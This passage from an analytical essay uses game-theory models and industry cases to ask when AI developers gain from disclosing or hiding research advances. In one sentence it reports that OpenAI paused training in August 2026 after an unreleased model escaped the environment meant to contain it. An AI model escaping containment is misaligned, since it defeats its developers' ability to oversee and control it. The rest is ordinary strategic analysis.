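Rivals can test a developer's public models and also train their own models on the answers. OpenAI could hide o1-preview's chains of thought, but it had to show customers the answers in order to sell the model.

Research papers spread methods more directly. OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself, but DeepSeek published a working alternative that anyone could use, including OpenAI's other competitors. A rival can also benefit from a paper when its own models learn the method in training. If GPT-6 Astra did learn SDPO from its training data, OpenAI's researchers could benefit from the technique without reading about it.

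A researcher who changes jobs takes along knowledge of which ideas failed, which is rarely published. Trade secret law forbids taking documents to a new employer, but it is hard to stop someone from using their memory of which approaches failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Theft could reveal much more, since stolen model weights would give a rival the research assistant itself, even if the rival did not understand how the developer had trained it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common actions the organisers saw. This is weak evidence about real companies,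 since players face no legal penalty for stealing, but it shows that theft quickly occurs to people put in that position.

If a secret will leak anyway, keeping it is worth less. In the earlier race between developers A and B, secrecy was worth 6 to A, which expected 60 if B learned nothing and 54 if B learned enough to speed up somewhat. Now suppose that the same knowledge leaks to B at a random time, at an average rate of *r* leaks per year. While the secret lasts, A's chance of winning is worth 50 a year and its research costs 5 a year. The race ends at a rate of 0.75 per year, and a leak reduces A's prospects to 54. By keeping quiet, A can then expect

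(45 + 54*r*) / (0.75 + *r*).

Without leaks this gives 60, as before. If the leak takes a year on average, A expects about 56.6 and secrecy is worth 2.6. If it takes three months, secrecy is worth less than 1. Even a modest benefit from announcing the advance, such as a few good recruits, could then outweigh that value.

A developer loses little from disclosure only when the information would have leaked anyway. Rivals can eventually infer the rough size of an advance from public models, so confirming it a few months early does the developer little harm. A departing employee or a thief might reveal the method, but usually to a single competitor, whereas publishing it would reveal it to all of them at once.

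### Compute, data and internal tools

A rival that knows exactly what the leader did may still be unable to repeat it. Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's kind of reasoning requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power.

Copying a method can take a lot of computing power even if its description is short. In its first experiment with its method, DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, for a total of more than five million answers, some as long as a short book. A company copying a method from an incomplete description would also have to pay for failed attempts. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American developer therefore has more to fear from a disclosure that helps its large American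 rivals than from one that helps a Chinese company with few chips to spare.

Developers guard their data even when they release their models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed all the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Some data would be hard to copy in any case. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company whose engineers correct thousands of AI-written experiments every week has similar data for automating research, and a rival would have to create its own.

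A leader can also slow a rival down by keeping its best model for internal use. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the same speed-up applied to rebuilding a competitor's method, a job that took ten weeks with the newer model would take eighteen with the older one. Both of these models are on the market, so a rival can buy the better one, but it can't buy a model that the leader hasn't released.

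## Disclosure that makes a rival give up

Disclosing an intermediate result can benefit the leader of a race, even though it helps a rival, if it persuades that rival to stop competing. In a 2004 working paper, revised for publication in 2008, Gill worked out when this happens. He built on a simpler model by Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, in which disclosure can force a rival out of a race. In Gill's model, the rival gives up because the disclosure convinces it that the leader will finish the project.

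### Gill's model

Two firms, A and B, have each paid for the first stage of a research project. A, the leader, finishes that stage first. The quality of its result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only A knows it. A then decides whether to pay a development cost *c* to turn the result into a product, and whether to disclose the result. B sees any disclosure, but not whether A has paid *c*. B then gets its own result, whose quality is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and decides whether to pay *c*.

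A firm that continues always develops a product, and finishing first brings no extra reward. The product's value lies between the quality of the firm's intermediate result, *x*, and 1, so the firm expects a product worth (1 + *x*)/2. The firm keeps all of that value if its rival quits. If both firms continue, each keeps only a fraction α (alpha) of its product's value, so a low α means fierce competition.

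Disclosure helps B if A's result is better than its own. If A's result is *a* and B's is *b*, disclosure raises B's result to

max(*b*, *b* + *s*(*a* − *b*)).

The spillover *s* is the share of the gap that B can close. If *s* is 0.3, for example, B closes 30% of it.

A firm that knows its rival has quit should continue if (1 + *x*)/2 is at least *c*, so its result must be at least 2*c* − 1. If it knows its rival is continuing, it can expect only α(1 + *x*)/2, so its result must be at least 2*c*/α − 1. This cut-off is higher because the firm has to share the market. A follower whose result lies between the two cut-offs will continue if it thinks the leader has quit, and quit if it thinks the leader is continuing.

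The follower can use disclosure to judge whether the leader will continue its project or abandon it, because disclosing has a small cost. Gill mentions the journal *Research Disclosure*, which charged $120 a page to publish a firm's findings. A leader about to abandon its project would have no reason to pay even that.

Gill suggests that Boeing may have used disclosure to make a rival give up. In January 2003 the company named its planned airliner the 7E7 and described the name as a signal of its commitment to the project. Five months later it revealed that it would build most of the wing and fuselage from composite materials. Gill gives no evidence that these disclosures deterred anyone, and Airbus later launched a competing aircraft, the A350.

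### Announcing a good result and hiding a better one

If *c* is 0.6 and α is 0.8, the two cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.5. With a result of 0.4, B expects to gain 0.1 by continuing if A has quit, and to lose 0.04 if A is continuing.

Now let the spillover be 0.3. If A discloses a result of 0.55, B's result rises to 0.445. This is still below 0.5, so B quits, and A expects a profit of 0.175 instead of 0.02. If A discloses a result of 0.9, B's result rises to 0.55 and B stays. Both disclosures convince B that A is continuing, but the better result also gives B enough help to compete.

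But A has to choose before it knows B's result, so it must consider every result B might have. With a spillover of 0.3, even a leader at 0.9 gains on average by disclosing. If A says nothing, B assumes that A has quit and continues with any result above 0.2, so it has an 80% chance of staying. If A discloses its 0.9, B continues only with a result of at least 0.33, and its chance of staying falls to 67%.

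A benefits from hiding its best results once the spillover is above roughly 0.37. With a spillover of 0.5, A abandons the project if its result is below one third, discloses results between one third and two thirds, and hides anything better. If B hears nothing, A is equally likely to have quit or to be hiding a very good result, so B continues if its own result is at least one third, which has a 67% chance of happening. Disclosing a result of 0.55 would lower B's chance of continuing to 55%, while disclosing 0.9 would raise it to 90%.

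### When silence deters as well

Gill finds four patterns, depending on the development cost and the strength of competition.

| Case | Example | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, mild competition | *c* = 0.3, α = 0.8 | Always continues, never discloses | Always continues |
| Medium cost, mild competition | *c* = 0.6, α = 0.8 | Abandons poor results, discloses middling ones and hides very good ones if the spillover is large | Needs a better result to continue if the leader discloses |
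| Medium cost, fierce competition | *c* = 0.3, α = 0.4 | Always continues, never discloses | Quits if its result is below 0.5 |
| High cost | *c* = 0.6, α = 0.4 | Continues if its result is above 0.2, and either always discloses or never does | Quits if the leader discloses, or if it never expected disclosure |

With medium costs and fierce competition, silence deters the follower just as well as disclosure would. In the example, a follower that expects the leader to continue will quit half the time. This makes continuing worthwhile even for a leader with the worst possible result, because its expected return is 0.35 and the cost is 0.3. The follower can work this out, so it assumes the leader is continuing whether or not the leader discloses. Disclosure would not make the follower any more certain of this, but might help the follower. Gill also finds equilibria in which such a leader always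 discloses. He considers them unconvincing because the follower would have to treat silence as a sign that the leader might have quit, even though a leader in that position would always continue.

When costs are high, the leader's choice depends on what the follower expects. If leaders normally disclose, the follower takes silence to mean that the leader has quit, so a leader that is continuing has to disclose. If leaders normally say nothing, the follower still thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader is continuing. Even with a perfect result, it would expect only 0.52 from a product that costs 0.6 to develop, so it quits. Gill shows that silence can make the follower quit in this way only if α is at most one half.

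The fraction α can also stand for each firm's chance of winning a disputed patent, and the published version of Gill's paper treats the race as a patent contest. If the patent office grants disputed patents less often, the follower has less reason to continue. Gill finds that the office can raise welfare by adjusting this chance, because fewer firms then duplicate each other's work.

### Early and late successes

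Both of Gill's firms know that their project can succeed. Bag and Dasgupta (1995), in *Strategic R and D success announcements*, study a two-stage race in which the firms are unsure about each other and about whether the project is feasible. They find that a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough and otherwise hides it.

The equilibrium in Song and Zhao's model follows the same pattern. In their numerical example, disclosure gives the rival the whole first-stage solution, and there is an 80% chance that the first stage is solvable. If it is, each firm needs a year on average to solve it, and the second stage takes two years on average. The first firm to disclose a first-stage solution earns 1, and the final product earns 0.2. Working on the first stage costs 0.8 a year. With these values, each firm announces a solution found in roughly the first five weeks, hides one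 found in the following ten, and gives up if it has found nothing after fifteen.

A firm that discloses before its rival has a solution expects 1.1, which is the reward of 1 plus an even chance of winning the final 0.2. If it hides the solution and the rival gives up, it gets the full 1.2, but if the rival also solves the first stage, the two share the rewards and each expects only 0.6. A firm that succeeds on the first day would have to hide its solution for fifteen weeks, and because the rival might catch up in that time, it expects only about 1.06 from hiding. A firm that succeeds shortly before the rival is due to quit runs almost no such risk, so it expects close to 1.2 from hiding.

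If research costs 0.2 a year instead of 0.8, the firms keep going for about eighty weeks and announce successes for the first seventy. They still keep successes secret for the last ten weeks. The length of this secret period depends on the two rewards and how quickly firms solve each stage, but not on the cost of research.

In this model the rival gives up because it hears nothing, so secrecy has the same effect as disclosure in Gill's model. Secrecy is unlikely to make a large AI developer abandon automated research altogether, because these companies already know that such research helps. But if a rival has spent months failing to make a particular technique work and is about to drop it, a developer that has succeeded with the technique should keep that secret.

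### What announcements of patent applications show

Announcing a patent application reveals that an advance exists, but not how it works. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for eighteen months, but the applicant can announce it sooner. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that may have a new technology and a follower deciding whether to develop its own version.

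An announcement makes the follower's research less valuable, because the leader may obtain a patent and charge for a licence. It also makes the follower more optimistic, because the leader's success suggests that similar research will work. This second effect is stronger when the two firms' chances of success are more closely linked.

In the model's illustrative example, the follower's research costs 0.33 and has a 50% chance of success if the follower knows nothing about the leader. A success is worth 2 if the leader has no new technology, but only 0.375 if the leader has one, which is the amount the follower can expect to save in licence fees.

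Suppose first that the link is weak, so that the leader's success raises the follower's chance to only 60%. After an announcement, the follower expects to gain 0.6 × 0.375, or about 0.23, and gives up. If it learns nothing from silence, it expects to gain about 0.51 and invests. With a strong link, the leader's success raises the follower's chance to 95%, and the leader's failure lowers it to 5%. An announcement then raises the follower's expected gain from about 0.23 to 0.36, so it invests.

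The announcement also affects sales of existing products. If firms compete mainly on output, a rival that learns of the leader's better technology will tend to produce less, which benefits the leader. If they compete on price, the rival will tend to cut its prices. The model therefore predicts more announcements in industries where firms compete on output, and in industries where firms' research successes are not closely linked.

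Angenendt and Ganglmair tested this with 1,797 American press releases about patent applications from 2015 to 2021. They found at least one announcement in 35% of the industries where firms appeared to compete through output, and in 30% of those where firms appeared to compete on price. Announcements were also less common in industries where firms sold similar products, which Angenendt and Ganglmair used as a sign that the firms' research was closely linked.

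Both findings fit the model, but the data do not show whether any rival stopped its research. Some firms probably aimed their announcements at investors, since announcements were more common in industries with many very small firms.

AI developers use similar methods to build similar products, so one company's success is good evidence of what the others could achieve. In this model, that makes an announcement more likely to encourage rivals. The deterrent is also missing if the leader keeps its method secret instead of patenting it, because a rival that finds the same method independently can use it without paying the leader.

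### Can a large AI developer quit?

In Gill's model, a firm's decision depends only on the cost it has yet to pay. A developer that has signed long contracts for computing power has in effect already spent part of its development cost. In the example with *c* at 0.6 and α at 0.8, a follower that has committed a third of the development cost has 0.4 left to pay. The higher cut-off then falls from 0.5 to 0, so the follower continues however poor its result is and whatever the leader discloses.

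The commitment is weaker if the developer has another use for its computers. A cloud company gives up rental income by keeping them for its own research. It may also profit from a rival's success. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that Microsoft and Amazon are both large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the chief executives of both companies have said they are comfortable with others taking the lead. If quitting were worth 0.1 to the follower in the example instead of nothing, the follower would need a result of 0.75 to continue.

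Even so, Siegler observes that both companies still seem to be trying to build frontier models. In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). But Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon did this to concentrate on a single new frontier model.

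Siegler links the new attitude at Microsoft and Amazon mainly to complaints about the cost of AI. Both companies want to direct each customer to a suitable model at a good price, whoever built it. Their rivals' lead probably mattered too, since companies behind the frontier can dismiss it more easily. But Microsoft and Amazon could see that lead in the products on sale, and there is no sign that an announcement about research in progress changed their minds.

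Google has fallen behind in the AI race without quitting. Siegler writes that it was caught off guard when the race began, recovered until some people thought it was pulling away, and had fallen behind again by summer 2026. A company with large revenues from other businesses can survive several such setbacks, and each recovery gives it more reason to expect another.

### New entrants and smaller developers

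A company that has not yet entered a race is easier to deter than one that has finished the first stage, because it still has to pay for both stages. With *c* at 0.6 and α at 0.8, a firm that expected no competition would pay up to 0.16 for the first stage. If it knew that a leader would continue, and it could learn nothing from that leader, it would pay at most 0.05. A first stage that costs 0.1 would therefore keep it out. If it had already paid the 0.1, it would still have a 50% chance of getting a result good enough to continue.

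Smaller developers are also easier to deter if they rent their computing power, because they can stop paying for it sooner. The Chinese start-up 01.AI rented its computing power and left the frontier race, but a rival's announced lead was probably not the main reason.

Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to build frontier models, and investors soon valued it at $1 billion. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI announced o1, Lee told TMTPost (2024) that many companies in China and the United States were racing in the same direction. OpenAI's lead had evidently not persuaded them to stop. Lee expected high costs to reduce the number of companies doing pre-training, the initial training of a model on a very large amount of data. But he thought China's six main start-ups could still find the money and chips if they had the talent and determination.

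Two months later, 01.AI began moving its pre-training and infrastructure teams to other work. Explaining the decision in January 2025 in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, and that 01.AI needed to start making a profit. It would keep training models, but none larger than its existing Yi-Lightning. TechNode (2025) described this as giving up pre-training models with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

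Later accounts give DeepSeek a larger role. In Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), Lee expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive a shake-up in China that DeepSeek had triggered. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, DeepSeek's open-weight releases made it uneconomic for most companies to train their own models, and Lee conceded the race. His company no longer builds foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others base their products, and instead adapts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI for business customers.

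01.AI began restructuring about five weeks before DeepSeek released R1, its best-known release, so R1 does not appear to have started this retreat. Earlier DeepSeek models may have contributed, and R1 may have turned a partial retreat into a complete one.

DeepSeek also put pressure on 01.AI by giving away finished models that competed with 01.AI's own, whereas Gill's leader puts pressure on its rival by proving that it will continue an unfinished project. In Gill's model, free competing products would lower α. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while *c* stays at 0.6, the higher cut-off rises from 0.5 to 1, and almost every follower quits.

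A leader may also gain less from a rival's exit than Gill assumes. Alibaba's AI division made offers to members of 01.AI's pre-training team, and 01.AI's infrastructure team joined Alibaba's cloud business. DeepSeek therefore had one fewer competitor at the frontier, but Alibaba, a much larger competitor, had the chance to hire experienced staff.

### When the leader's commitment is already obvious

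Disclosure deters the follower in Gill's model by removing its doubt about whether the leader will continue. But few people in the industry doubt that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google intend to build more models. If the follower with a result of 0.4 already assumes the leader will continue, it will quit without any disclosure. If the leader instead discloses a result of 0.9, a spillover of 0.3 raises the follower's result to 0.55 and keeps it in the race.

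Rivals have more reason for doubt when a developer pauses. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

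Neither company attributed its delay to a rival's lead. Siegler mentions more cynical explanations for the caution at leading developers, such as a wish to control spending before selling shares or a shortage of computing power. Whatever the reason, a company in this position could use a strong result to show that it was still serious. But because these were only delays, a rival that expected either company to withdraw for good would have been taking a large risk.

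A leader whose commitment is obvious might still discourage rivals by showing how far ahead it is. Gill's model leaves this out, because α is the same however good the leader's product is. He acknowledges that a firm's loss from competition would more realistically depend on how close the two products are, but says this quickly makes the model too hard to solve.

Changing this assumption can reverse the advice to hide very good results. If competing with a leader at 0.9 leaves the follower with 70% of its product's value instead of 80%, the higher cut-off rises to about 0.71, so the follower whose result rose to 0.55 quits after all. An AI developer with a large lead in research automation might also make a rival quit if it could show that its next few models would be much better than anything the rival could build.

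Even then, the rival would quit only if being far behind cost it most of its revenue. Siegler asks whether the best model will matter less in future than a good enough one at a reasonable price. If so, the rival could keep selling cheaper models for years, even if the leader convincingly proved its advantage.

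## Disclosure that makes a rival try harder

News of a leader's progress may lead a rival that stays in the race to spend less, or may prompt a complacent one to spend more. If the rival spends more, the leader would often have done better to keep quiet, even if the announcement revealed nothing about its method.

### Effort and distance

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers modelled a race in which luck affects how quickly each firm advances. As in Grossman and Shapiro's race, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. When the firms are nearly level, the next success may decide who wins, so each has much more to gain from achieving it first than when one firm is far ahead.

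Grossman and Shapiro also asked whether a firm that falls behind might work harder than it did when the race was level. In their main simulations it never did, though they found a simpler race in which it does. The follower has a reason to work less, because catching up is worth less to it than taking the lead would have been. But the leader usually speeds up, and facing a faster rival gives the follower a reason to speed up too.

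For example, suppose two firms race to complete two stages for a prize of 15. A firm can work slowly at no cost and finish a stage in a year on average, or pay 4 a year to work twice as fast. At the start, a firm whose rival works slowly expects a profit of 6 from working slowly too, and slightly less from working fast. Once one firm finishes the first stage, it switches to working fast because the prize is one stage away. The follower then expects 2.25 from working fast and 2.17 from working slowly, so it speeds up as well, and the leader expects 9.75. If the leader could hide its success and the follower suspected nothing, the leader would expect about 10.8.

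The leader loses here even though the follower has learned nothing about how to complete the first stage. Gill mentions a 2004 model by Gordon in which disclosure likewise gives away no knowledge but can spur on a rival that has also reached the intermediate stage.

### Narrow and wide leads

The effect of an announcement also depends on what the rival believed before. Suppose B needs three more steps to win a prize of 100. At normal speed, A and B are equally likely to be the next to complete a step. B can pay 26 for a crash programme that doubles its speed and raises its chance of being next to two in three.

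| Steps A still needs | B's chance of winning at normal speed | With a crash programme | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 24 |
| 3 | 50% | 79% | 29 |
| 2 | 31% | 59% | 28 |
| 1 | 13% | 30% | 17 |

Each percentage point is worth 1 to B, so B pays for the programme only if it thinks A needs two or three steps.

When A needs only two more steps but B believes it needs five, B works at normal speed, and A has a 69% chance of winning if it keeps quiet. If A proves how far it has got, B starts the programme and A's chance falls to 41%.

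If B believes that the two firms are level, it is already planning the programme. If A needs only one more step, proving this makes B cancel the plan and raises A's chance of winning from 70% to 88%. If A needs two more steps, the proof makes no difference because B goes ahead anyway. Announcing a narrow lead is therefore most harmful when the rival thinks it is well ahead, and announcing a wide lead helps most when the rival thinks the race is close and has not yet spent the money.

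In some contests, only the quality of a firm's best attempt counts. Rieck (2010), in *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests*, models two firms that can each develop up to two independent designs. Suppose each design costs 8 and the prize is 100. After the firms reveal their first designs, both try again if the better one falls below the 60th percentile of possible designs. If it falls between the 60th and 92nd percentiles, only the firm with the worse design tries again. Above the 92nd percentile, that firm has less than an 8% chance of beating the better design, so both stop.

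In the middle range, the follower works harder than the leader, which is the reverse of Harris and Vickers's result. A leader with a good design gains little from a second one because the follower probably won't beat the first.

With the same numbers, a firm that knows nothing about its rival's design stops if its own design is above roughly the 69th percentile. A firm at the 75th percentile would therefore stop, but it tries again if it learns that its rival is at the 80th, because a 20% chance of winning 100 is worth more than 8. A firm at the 50th percentile would try again without any news, but stops if it learns that its rival is at the 95th.

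Rieck finds that disclosure reduces total research and raises the firms' expected profits, and that firms will disclose voluntarily. The organiser, who wants the best possible design, does worse under disclosure if the prize is large compared with the cost of a design. These results assume that a firm reveals how good its design is but nothing that helps its rival build a better one.

### How people respond to a visible lead

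Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model experimentally and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers did not reduce their investment as the gap widened.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 tokens. In each round the players saw each other's totals and chose to invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 tokens. If both invested, each received an extra point, which represented what firms learn from each other. In theory, tied players should invest 2 points, and a player two or more points behind should invest nothing.

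In the longer races, players invested an average of 1.65 points when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Effort peaked when the players were level, but those behind still invested much more than the theory predicts for a wide gap. The extra investment rarely helped them, since players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time. After a company reveals a wide lead, its rival may therefore keep competing for longer than it should.

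Online contests offer evidence from people competing for money outside a laboratory. The website Kaggle runs contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and shows every team's score on a public leaderboard. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 of these contests, with an average prize of about $30,000. Because all of them had leaderboards, the study estimated how teams decide whether to continue and then simulated the same contests without one. In the simulations, the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger teams.

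Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 student contests and randomly gave half of them a leaderboard. The leaderboards increased both the number of submissions and the best score, which supports the result from the simulations. They found that leaderboards encourage more effort when the strong teams' scores vary a lot, because the lead then changes more often. The same could be true of AI developers that keep overtaking each other with new models.

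Visible competition was more discouraging in Gross (2017), *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, which covers 4,294 contests to design a company logo. Prizes were typically a few hundred dollars, and clients could rate each design from one to five stars, which all the competitors could see. Even strong designers tended to leave if the ratings showed that they were almost certain to win or to lose. Gross also reports an earlier experiment by Ederer and Fehr, in which the further apart people were after the first round, the less effort they made in the second.

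The ratings also taught designers about their own work. Designers whose first logo earned one star made a better second logo 51% of the time if they saw the rating, but only 26% of the time if they didn't. In Gross's simulations, ratings reduced participation but greatly increased the number of top-rated designs. Showing designers only their own ratings worked better still, because they learned just as much and fewer of them gave up. A developer that announces its lead discourages its rivals without helping them improve, unless it also reveals something about its method.

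### More help, less effort

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when competitors can see each other's methods. They recruited 733 programmers for a two-week contest, with $6,000 in prizes, to write software for analysing genetic sequences. One group could see each other's scores but not the code until the contest ended. In a second group, anyone could read and reuse a program as soon as its author submitted it, and half the prize money went to programmers whose code the winners had built on.

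| | Code secret until the end | Code open at once |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 100 |

Programmers in the open group also reported working fewer hours, about 10 on average compared with 14. They still produced the best program, because they spent their time improving approaches that already worked. A leader that published its method could similarly make its rivals work less and catch up faster.

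The different prize rules may explain part of the difference, and so may chance, since there was only one group of each kind. But a third group, whose code became open after the first week, fell in between, with 236 programs and a best score of 83.

These contests are better evidence of the direction of people's responses than of their size. A logo designer who gives up loses an afternoon's work and can enter another contest the next day. A company that has ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips can move its staff in a week, but it may need years to build more data centres or get out of its contracts. It may also have to keep shareholders and employees confident while it is behind. Competitors on Kaggle can trust the leaderboard because the website calculates the scores, whereas an AI developer has to decide whether to believe a rival's claims about its research.

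### When a leader wants its rival to work harder

A leader may want to encourage its rival if the leader benefits from the innovation no matter which of them finishes it. Gill cites a 1993 model by De Fraja in which firms disclose their knowledge for this reason.

In a simple example, A and B each need four years on average to develop a product worth 100 to the winner, and A spends 20 a year until one of them succeeds. If the loser gets nothing, A's expected payoff is 10. Sharing knowledge that halves B's expected time lowers this to 6.7, because A wins less often. If the loser earns 40, perhaps because it can sell something that works with the new product, sharing raises A's expected payoff from 30 to 33.3. A loses more often, but the race ends sooner and costs it less. In this example, sharing raises A's expected payoff whenever the loser gets more than 20.

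Microsoft and Amazon, as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, come closest to this position. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to gain from each other's success.

Sharing an advance can also make everyone try less hard. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) models several firms that share a technology and must each choose between using it and improving it. A small improvement makes the technology more profitable to use, so firms may stop working on larger improvements.

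Suppose three firms share a tool that earns a firm 10 in any month the firm uses it. A firm that spends the month improving the tool instead creates future benefits worth 12 to every firm, including itself. All three improve it, and each gains 36. If a small advance raises the monthly earnings from using the tool to 13, each firm uses it instead and gains only 13. Curello shows that firms can be better off if they are allowed to discard small advances, because they all then keep working on improvements.

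The firms in that model are partners, but a competitor could exploit a similar effect. According to *Some like it free*, a firm may give technology away so that its rivals wait and imitate that technology instead of investing in their own. An AI developer that released a reasonably good research assistant might tempt smaller companies to build on it and abandon their own. The release would probably have less effect on OpenAI or Google, which already have assistants they can keep improving.

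### Emergencies at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved several teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Google already knew how to build a chatbot before ChatGPT was released. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on, and in 2021 it had presented a conversational model called LaMDA without releasing it widely. Google resembled B in the numerical race when B thought it could work at normal speed.

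But Google also learned from ChatGPT's popularity that the prize was larger than it had thought. If the prize in the example rises from 100 to 200, each percentage point is worth 2, and B pays for the crash programme in every row of the table. Google might therefore have reacted in much the same way even if it had already judged the distance between the two companies correctly.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later OpenAI declared its own emergency, a "code red" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health.

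OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, too soon for it to have trained the model from scratch in response. The emergency could change which projects got people and computing power, and perhaps when products came out, but its effect on longer-term research is harder to judge. OpenAI may even have moved some people from that research to ChatGPT.

Altman had reacted similarly to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. He called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In each of these cases the rival had released something customers could use at once, so the company under pressure could test it and risked losing users to it.

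### Reactions to a lead in research

The founding of OpenAI is a better example of a reaction to a research lead. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company show that Altman approached Musk in May 2015. Altman thought someone would build advanced AI anyway and wanted it to be someone other than Google. DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, had published a program that taught itself to play Atari games but had no popular AI product. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Early in 2016, Musk urged his colleagues to offer researchers more money and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

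DeepMind's apparent lead thus helped to create a competitor, although in theory firms that have not yet entered a race are the easiest to deter. OpenAI's founders may have entered partly because they feared what would happen if Google won. Someone who would gain 100 from winning and lose 100 if a rival won has 200 at stake, which has the same effect on effort as doubling the prize. Many people at today's AI companies also believe it matters a great deal who builds the most powerful systems, so they may respond to a rival's lead more strongly than the commercial stakes alone would justify.

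DeepMind's reputation rested on published research and Google's money, while Anthropic's 2026 figures describe how fast it works internally. It is hard to tell whether these figures made anyone work harder, because outsiders might never find out if a rival moved researchers or computing power in response. OpenAI's timetable for building an automated researcher cannot be a response to Anthropic's June 2026 essay, because OpenAI announced it in October 2025.

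A claim like this should usually alarm rivals less than a successful product would, because they may doubt it and do not immediately lose customers to it. It is more likely to provoke a response from a company that has underestimated how much research AI can do, or that believes it is ahead.

Timing also matters, because a lead in research automation grows. In the earlier example, the lead is six months at the end of the first year and twelve months at the end of the second. If each step in the numerical race represents six months of ordinary work, an announcement after one year reveals a lead narrow enough to make B start its crash programme. After two years the lead might be wide enough to discourage B, but only if the end of the race is near. AI has no agreed finishing line, and a rival with enough money can reasonably hope to catch up in a later generation of models.

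## Concealment that keeps a rival on a slower path

News of a lead can also change what a rival works on. A rival that does not know it is behind may spend months looking for a tool the leader already has, when it would do better to build its product with its existing tools. The leader then gains by keeping quiet, even if an announcement would reveal nothing about how the tool works. In Gill's model, by contrast, leaders hide very good results because the results themselves would help the follower.

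### Using the old technology or searching for a new one

In Kim and Poggi's race, the first firm to develop a product wins the whole prize. Both firms start with an old technology, and a firm using it finishes at rate λL (lambda-L). A firm can instead search for a new technology, which it finds at rate μ (mu). It can then finish at a faster rate, λH. Each firm pays a cost *c* per year until the race ends.

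Suppose λL is 1 per year, μ is 2 and λH is 5. Developing the product with the old technology then takes a year on average. Finding the new technology takes six months on average, and developing the product with it takes another ten weeks, so a firm with no competitor should search for the new technology. In AI development, research automation corresponds to the new technology.

A follower whose rival already has the new technology has much less time. If it develops the product with the old technology, it has a 1 in 6 chance of finishing before the leader. If it searches, it has a 2 in 7 chance of finding the new technology before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of winning, which makes 1 in 7 overall. It should therefore stop searching and build with the old technology, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. With these numbers, searching is better only if the rival's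 expected rate of finishing is below 3 per year.

A follower that cannot see the leader's progress does not know when to fall back. A leader with the new technology would probably have finished quickly, so a race that is still going suggests that the leader lacks it. This limits how suspicious the follower becomes as time passes. In the example, the follower's estimate that the leader has the technology never rises above 40%. A 40% chance of facing a rate of 5 gives an expected rate of 2, which is below 3, so the follower keeps searching until the race ends.

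The follower is harder to mislead when the search is slower. If finding the technology took seven and a half months on average, the follower would search for about fifteen weeks and then move a third of its resources back to the old technology.

In the original example, a leader that has the new technology wins 86% of the time if the follower keeps searching and 83% of the time if it falls back. The leader's gain from concealment is small because the follower is likely to lose either way.

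### Patent the technology or hide it

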